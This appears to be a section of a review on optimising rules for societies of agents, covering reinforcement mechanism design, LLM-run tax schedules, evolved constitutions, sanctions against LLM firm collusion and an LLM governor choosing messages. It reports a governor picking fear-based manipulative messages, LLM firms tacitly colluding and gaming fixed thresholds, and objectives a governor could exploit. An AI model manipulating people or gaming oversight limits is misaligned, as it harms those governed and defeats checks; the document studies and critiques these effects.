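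The learned governor worked well on its training networks over 200 steps. On new networks and over 20,000 steps, cooperation declined in two of the four network types and inequality rose. Oin and colleagues also fitted a simpler rule to the governor's choices. It mixes equal shares, proportional shares and payments to the pool's owner, with weights that depend on the members' average resources and the owner's number of neighbours. This rule kept cooperation high in all four types. Like the formula above, it was readable and lost little or no performance. It is unclear whether the rule would work for people, since nobody has shown that people in such a network copy their neighbours in this way.

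### Evidence from online marketplaces

When a shopper searches for a product online, the shopping site decides which sellers to show. Each showing is called an "impression", and sellers adapt their prices to how the site allocates impressions. In *Reinforcement mechanism design*, Tang (2017) proposed learning such rules from the data that a platform collects. Tang applied the idea to impressions on the Chinese shopping site Taobao and to minimum prices in advertising auctions on the search engine Baidu. In experiments, the learned rules did better than those the companies were using at the time. These results are promising, but they do not amount to a live deployment.

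*Reinforcement Mechanism Design for e-commerce* (Cai, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, 2017) tested a governor entirely on simulated sellers and buyers. The governor sees each seller's impressions, price, sales and revenue from the previous round, then divides the next round's impressions among the sellers to maximise total revenue. The sellers choose prices using one of four standard learning algorithms. With 200 sellers, the governor earned more revenue than two simple allocation rules and a general-purpose learning algorithm. It also earned the most with 10,000 sellers, whom the researchers split into 50 separate groups to keep the problem manageable.

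The objective was revenue, which can conflict with the interests of some sellers. In the model, a buyer who sees an item at price p, between 0 and 1, buys it with probability 1 − p. A seller with no costs makes the most profit at a price of 0.5, which brings in revenue of 0.25 per impression. A seller whose item costs 0.6 makes the most profit at 0.8, which brings in 0.16. A governor that maximises revenue therefore has a reason to stop showing the second seller's item.

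*Speeding up the Metabolism in E-commerce by Reinforcement Mechanism Design* (He and Da, 2018) came somewhat closer to a real marketplace. He and Da worked at Alibaba, which owns Taobao, and tested their governor in a simulator modelled on one of the largest shopping platforms. The governor takes into account whether a product is new, growing, mature or in decline. A rule based only on current sales would neglect new products, so the governor also factors in the long-term return from showing them. Results from a simulator based on a real platform are better evidence than results from invented sellers, but they still depend on guesses about how sellers would respond to a new rule.

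Some of those responses are dishonest. *Reinforcement Mechanism Design for Fraudulent Behaviour in e-Commerce* (2018) describes sellers who fake transactions to make the platform show their products more often, which raises their revenue but not the platform's. A simulator trained on sales records would learn from the fake transactions too. It would reproduce the tricks that work under the old rule, but might include none of those sellers would invent under the new one.

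## Written rules optimised for societies of language models

Large language models can avoid the limits of simulators built on past behaviour, because they can read a rule they have never seen and work out a response. Companies also increasingly use them as agents, for example to book travel or negotiate purchases. A governor of such agents can test a rule on the same models the rule will later apply to.

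Language-model agents usually adapt through their prompts, while their weights stay fixed. A program adds recent results to each agent's prompt, and the model can take them into account in its next decision. The rule can also be a text, which people can read and correct. But developers train language models to follow instructions, so an agent may obey a written rule because it is in the prompt, not because experience has shown that obeying benefits it.

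### A tax schedule proposed by a language model

*LLM Economist* studies the AI Economist's problem using language models as both the government and the taxpayers. Its 100 workers are copies of a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, each given a short biography, such as that of a 32-year-old entrepreneur who sees higher taxes as a punishment for success. The workers' skills follow the distribution of incomes in US census data from 2023. At each step, a worker chooses to work between 0 and 100 hours a week and earns its skill times its hours. As in the AI Economist, everyone receives an equal share of the tax revenue, and work lowers utility. In one version, a worker also loses a fixed amount of utility when the model playing it responds that it is dissatisfied with its taxes.

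The governor is another copy of the same model. At the start of each tax year, it reads a summary of incomes and utilities, recent welfare levels and the best tax schedule so far. It then raises or lowers the rate in each of seven brackets by up to 20 percentage points. It calculates no gradients, and its weights never change.

The governor's objective is Σᵢ uᵢ / zᵢ, where uᵢ is worker i's utility and zᵢ its income before tax, so poorer workers count for more. As printed, the formula can also give a higher total when workers earn less. If utility were the square root of income, a worker earning 10,000 would add 100/10,000 = 0.01 to the total, but the same worker earning 2,500 would add 50/2,500 = 0.02. A governor could then raise its score by discouraging work. Incomes before tax reportedly stayed stable, so this probably does not explain the results.

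The governor's schedule raised welfare by 93% compared with the US federal rates. A schedule based on the Saez approach raised it by 114%, but the researchers found that schedule by making small changes to the governor's solution. The result therefore shows how far the governor fell short, not what the Saez formula could have achieved alone. The Saez schedule also beat the governor's in a simpler version with three brackets, although the paper's abstract describes the governor as improving on Saez solutions. In a separate comparison, more capable models came closer to maximum welfare, reaching 90% of it with Llama and 98% with GPT-4o.

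The researchers also tested how long the governor should wait between tax changes. They write that welfare stalled below 65% of the optimum with waits of 5 or 10 steps, but their results table lists waits of 8 and 16 steps, apparently for the same runs.

| Steps per tax year | Steps in the whole run | Tax years in the run | Welfare as a share of the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 310 | about 39 | 62.3% |
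| 16 | 600 | about 38 | 64.9% |
| 64 | 2,000 | about 31 | 84.9% |
| 128 | 6,000 | about 47 | 90.0% |
| 256 | 6,000 | about 23 | 90.0% |

After a tax change, the workers' utility kept rising for about 120 steps as they adjusted their hours, which fits the plateau from 128 steps onwards. The result agrees with the theory that a governor learns best when it updates much more slowly than its agents. However, the runs with short years were also much shorter overall, so their workers had less time to learn under any schedule. Running every version for 6,000 steps would show how much of the difference comes from the length of the year.

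A second test varied the governor's prompt. One sentence told the governor to try different tax rates, and another told it to settle on the best ones it had found. Welfare reached 84.9% of the optimum with both sentences, 77.9% without the first, and 63.0% without the second. The AI Economist controlled the same balance between exploration and exploitation with an entropy bonus that shrank during training.

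In another version, the workers elected one of themselves as governor each tax year. In a society of three, two workers kept electing each other, and the third got about 25% less utility than they did. Koster and colleagues conceded that their own use of voting posed the same danger to minorities.

### Searching for a constitution

The rule in these experiments was still a list of tax rates. In *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination*, Kumar, Saito and colleagues (2026) searched instead for a good "constitution", a prioritised list of plain-language rules that every agent receives in its prompt.

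The society consists of six language-model agents on a grid of six by six squares. One team of three needs 150 units of wood to build a shelter, and the other needs 120 units of stone and 30 gems to build a market. In each of 40 turns, an agent can do one thing, such as move, gather, deliver, send a message, steal or attack. It sees only the squares next to it. Every ten turns, an "Overseer" removes the agent that has delivered the least. The governance utility is

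S = max(0, 0.5P + 0.3V − 0.2C),

where P is the completed share of the two projects, V the share of agents that survive and C a measure of attacks and thefts. The Overseer always removes four of the six agents, so V cannot exceed 1/3 and S cannot exceed 0.6.

The search is a genetic algorithm, like the one Bou and colleagues used to set a fine, but a language model makes the changes.

1. Three separate populations, each with room for ten constitutions, start from one that tells agents to sabotage, hoard and look after themselves.
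2. A language model receives one of the constitutions with its results and writes an improved version.
3. Two simulations with the new version determine its score, and the program keeps it if it does well enough.
4. Every five iterations, the best fifth of each population moves to the next one, so that a good idea can spread.
5. The search ends after 30 iterations at most.

The best constitution has seven rules:

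1. Deliver any resource your team needs at once.
2. Keep your deliveries above those of your lowest teammate.
3. If you are carrying nothing useful, gather what your team needs.
4. Move towards the resource your team lacks most.
5. Give any surplus to teammates.
6. Send a message only if you find at least two needed units on one square.
7. Do not attack or steal unless someone attacks you.

| Constitution | P | V | C | S |
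|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage and hoard | 26% | 0% | 100% | 0 |
| Hand-written: be helpful, harmless and honest | 30% | 33% | 0% | 0.249 |
| Written by the language model Claude 4.5 Opus | 51% | 33% | 9% | 0.332 |
| Evolved | 91% | 33% | 0% | 0.556 |

The evolved rules scored 123% more than the hand-written ones and 67% more than Claude's. Almost all of the margin came from higher productivity. Agents spent 62% of their actions on messages and gifts under the hand-written rules, compared with 0.9% under the evolved rules. An agent can do only one thing per turn, so it can't gather or deliver on a turn when it sends a message.

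However, the comparison makes the search look better than it should. The hand-written constitution applies its three principles to the game only loosely. It tells agents to gather and deliver resources and to share information, but not when to deliver or which resources to put first. Kumar and colleagues write that Claude knew the objective, but the prompt they print describes the game without giving the formula for S. The search received a score for every attempt. Its prompt also included questions about whether the rules were specific enough and whether agents were wasting turns, which hinted at the answer it found. A person who had watched a few games might also have written "deliver at once", but the experiment didn't include such a person.

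The published settings also do not allow the reported 91% completion of both projects, which takes about 270 units. An agent gathers one unit per turn, and after the Overseer's removals the six agents have only 180 turns between them. They also need some of those turns for moving and delivering. The simulation must have differed from its description, although all four constitutions presumably faced the same version.

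Kumar and colleagues see readability as a major advantage of written rules over a neural network that sets rules. A reader can check when agents will send messages, for example, or notice that rule 2 cannot protect everyone, since some agent always has the lowest total. But a reader cannot tell how well a rule will work just by reading it. A constitution called "Altruistic Helper" scored only 0.22 because agents passed resources to each other instead of delivering them. Another, "Aggressive Defender", led to open conflict and scored 0.05.

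### Rules from outside and rules from within

The search imposes its rules on the agents, but agents could also write their own. Niranjani, Kumar and Tan (2026) compared the two approaches in *Internal vs. External*. In the internal version, the agents started with no rules, and every ten turns each could propose up to two amendments. All the agents voted on the proposals. In the external version, the agents received a fixed constitution from an evolutionary search. A control group had no constitution.

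The comparison used a longer version of the grid game, a market where agents trade goods in pairs, and a public goods game. In the public goods game, six players receive 10 tokens each per round and decide how many to put into a shared pool. The game multiplies the pool by m and divides it equally. With m = 1.5, everyone gets 15 if all contribute everything, but if only one player contributes nothing, that player gets 22.5. Players can also pay one token to take three from somebody else. As before, every ten turns an Overseer removes the agent with the worst results.

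The researchers evolved the public goods constitution at m = 1.5 and also used it unchanged at lower values of m. The table shows S averaged over ten runs.

| Game | No constitution | Agents' own rules | Evolved rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 0.257 | 0.319 | 0.458 |
| Trading | 0.429 | 0.419 | 0.438 |
| Public goods, m = 1.5 | 0.336 | 0.376 | 0.472 |
| Public goods, m = 1 | 0.422 | 0.465 | 0.475 |
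| Public goods, m = 0.75 | 0.513 | 0.536 | 0.477 |

The evolved rules clearly outperformed the alternatives in the grid game and in public goods at m = 1.5. In trading, where a good trade depends on what each side privately wants, no constitution made a significant difference. In public goods at m = 0.75, the evolved rules became the worst option. Contributing destroys value in that setting, since each player gets 7.5 if everyone contributes everything and keeps 10 if nobody does, but the players still followed the constitution's instruction to contribute 10 tokens.

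Niranjani and colleagues conclude that evolved rules perform better in stable conditions and that agents' own rules adapt better to change. But a fixed rule can also handle change if it is conditional. For example, "Contribute everything if m is above 1, and otherwise nothing" would have worked at every value of m in the table. The search did not favour such a rule because it tested rules only at m = 1.5.

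None of the 30 groups that wrote their own rules told members to spend tokens on punishing others, while the evolved public goods constitution did. Niranjani and colleagues think this explains much of the difference in performance. But players with the evolved rules nearly always contributed everything, so they had almost nobody to punish. The instruction to contribute might have been enough without the threat of punishment. Players seem to have punished each other even without a constitution. The paper doesn't report how much they spent on punishment, but the scores of individual runs at m = 1 imply that it was about 2% of their tokens. Since each token spent on punishment destroys three more, this spending would account for their lower productivity.

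The agents' own rules had a different weakness. In 29 of the 30 groups, the agents adopted penalties that required an administration to carry them out, such as automatic deductions from players who contributed too little. The simulation had no administration, so these rules worked only if agents chose to respect them. The agents also had far less opportunity to improve their rules. They voted only four or eight times in a run, without debate, whereas the search could test 30 rounds of revisions.

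Both comparisons used a single language model, GPT-OSS-120B, and the best rules may differ for other models. Fei, Guo and Xiao (2026), in *When Agents Evolve, Institutions Follow*, organised teams of cooperating agents to resemble seven historical governments. The structure based on Tang-dynasty China had the highest success rate with one model (88%) and the lowest with another (27%).

### Prohibitions with and without sanctions

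A written rule may need enforcement to work. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, tested this in a Cournot market where two firms run by language models sold two products. The firms can collude without communicating if each leaves one product to the other. The researchers graded each run by how far specialisation and concentration exceeded their levels in the competitive equilibrium. With no rules, 45 of 90 runs reached the most severe grade. When the prompt prohibited collusion and market division, 40 did, which is not a reliable improvement.

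The third version used a "governance graph", a public list of the states a firm can be in and the permitted moves between them. A firm moves from active to warned, fined and finally suspended, and it can also move back. One program checks public market data for signs of collusion, and another applies the sanctions. Fines take 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, with a minimum of $200. With this version, only 5 of 90 runs reached the most severe grade. The researchers chose the fines and other settings in preliminary trials and kept them fixed in the main experiment.

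Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues give a simple condition for deterrence,

pS ≥ Δπ,

where p is the probability that collusion leads to a sanction, S here is the cost of that sanction and Δπ is the extra profit from colluding. If collusion earns an extra 100 and leads to a sanction half the time, the sanction must cost at least 200. The firms did not simply calculate this in advance and obey, since 81 of the 90 runs included at least one warning or sanction. The experiment also does not isolate the effect of the fines. Each round, firms received a notice with their status and, as advice on recovery, an instruction to diversify across products. A version with the notices but no fines would show how much the advice achieved by itself.

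In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026), five language models share a fishery for 12 rounds and write their own laws. They propose laws as short programs, see a test of what each would do, and vote. The simulation then enforces any law that passes. When fish were plentiful, 75.0% of groups that governed themselves reached the end without anyone starving, compared with 52.5% of groups that did not. This difference is not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. When the fishery could no longer feed all five agents, self-government raised the share only from 0% to 2.5%.

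The agents often proposed laws that would have saved the rest of the group by removing members, but they usually voted them down. In a controlled test of one such law, when voters saw a one-sentence summary, approval was 12% if the preview named the agent to be removed and 74% if the removal would happen only in a later round. When they saw the full program instead, approval was 4% and 35% respectively. Most voters who read the delayed version mentioned the removal in their reasons, so they had understood it. A readable law can therefore still pass or fail because of how a ballot presents it.

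### When the governor maximises the wrong thing

A governor that works through language can also choose what to tell people, and some effective messages are manipulative. *LLM Constitutional Multi-Agent Governance* (De Curtò and de Zarzà, 2026) simulated a governor whose objective was cooperation in a network of 80 agents. Ten times per run, a language model proposed a message campaign, and the researchers' program added variants, some deliberately manipulative, to make six candidates. The governor chose the candidate with the highest expected effect on cooperation, which was a message based on fear all ten times.

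The researchers planted the fear-based messages as a stress test, whereas the language model's own proposals consistently made moral appeals with factual claims. The experiment shows what a selector does when manipulation works and its objective doesn't penalise it, but not that a language model would resort to manipulation unprompted.

De Curtò and de Zarzà then added constraints. A filter rejected any message that used fear, made exaggerated or misleading claims, or exceeded an intensity of 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the full version, the governor also lost points for intensity and other signs of manipulation. The program also reduced the effect of each message by 30% and made it fade faster. They scored the results by multiplying cooperation by measures of autonomy, integrity (roughly, the honesty of the messages) and fairness between well-connected agents and others.

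| | No constraints | Filter only | Full version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | 0.873 | 0.802 | 0.770 |
| Autonomy | 0.867 | 0.960 | 0.985 |
| Integrity | 0.959 | 0.988 | 0.995 |
| Fairness | 0.888 | 0.964 | 0.982 |
| Product of all four | 0.645 | 0.733 | 0.741 |

The full set of constraints lowered cooperation by about ten percentage points, and the filter alone lowered it by seven. Whether the constraints are worth this loss depends on how much weight cooperation gets in the score. If cooperation counted twice in the product, the filter alone would score highest, at 0.588, compared with 0.571 for the full version and 0.563 for no constraints.

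Some cost was certain from the start because of how the model works. Its agents are not language models but follow a fixed formula. An agent cooperates with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−x)), where x = −0.25 + 2.1p + 0.85es.

Here p is how cooperative the agent already is, e is its exposure to messages, and s is its susceptibility to them. Autonomy is 1 − 0.18 × (the average of es). A higher es therefore raises cooperation and lowers autonomy, whatever the messages contain. The experiment illustrates a trade-off that its formulas assume, and it cannot show how large that trade-off would be for people.

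### Gaming a fixed threshold

A constraint with a fixed limit gives the governor a new target, the limit itself. De Curtò and de Zarzà's filter-only governor picked the most intense message that the filter allowed, which is the obvious way to maximise cooperation under a cap. All 23 messages that the full version rejected exceeded the intensity limit, so the experiment never tested the ban on fear separately, as a mild message based on fear would have done.

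Agents can exploit limits in the same way. In the Cournot market, a firm can recover its good standing only if concentration, the sum of the firms' squared market shares for a product, is at most 0.65. If each firm sells 77% of one product and 23% of the other, concentration is 0.77² + 0.23² ≈ 0.646, so the two could divide most of the market and still pass this test. They would also have to pass a separate check on specialisation, but that check also has a threshold.

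Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that firms may learn to game the thresholds. Their main results cannot rule this out, because the study scores collusion using the same kinds of measurement that trigger the sanctions. The prices buyers pay would be a more independent test. The governance graph's public records would help reveal gaming, and the researchers propose searching for loopholes and revising the rules. Such revisions would restore the outer loop that a fixed graph lacks, but publishing them would also show firms the new limits.

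### Learning or following instructions

The clearest test of whether agents learn is to change the payoffs and keep the written rules the same. Niranjani and colleagues did this in the public goods game, and the players kept contributing even when it cost them money. Players without a constitution did much better at m = 0.75, so the model could respond to the new payoffs, but players with a constitution apparently followed the written rule instead. In Kumar and colleagues' society, too, 75% of the actions taken by agents with the evolved rules were productive in the first ten turns, compared with 85% later, so the agents were largely doing what the rules required before they had much experience to learn from.

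By contrast, the firms in the Cournot market largely ignored a written prohibition. One possible reason is that "contribute 10 tokens" names an exact action, while a ban on dividing the market is open to interpretation. The firms' prompts also told them to maximise long-run profit, and even the prohibition repeated that aim. The experiments also used different models, so none of these explanations is certain.

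In *LLM Economist*, a program did much of the taxpayers' learning. The taxpayers took about 120 steps to adjust to a new schedule, but the program compared their recent results and told them what to conclude, for example that their hours were too low and that they should work more. The model carried out this advice. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues suggest training models on the warnings and sanctions they receive, which would store what they learn in their weights.

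Obedient agents are convenient for a governor because a new rule takes effect at once, but they are less likely to reveal that a rule is bad. Learning agents would eventually have stopped contributing at m = 0.75, which would have alerted the governor. With obedient agents, S stayed between 0.47 and 0.48 at all three values of m. S compares the agents' wealth with what full contribution would produce, so a governor that watched only this score would not have detected the problem.
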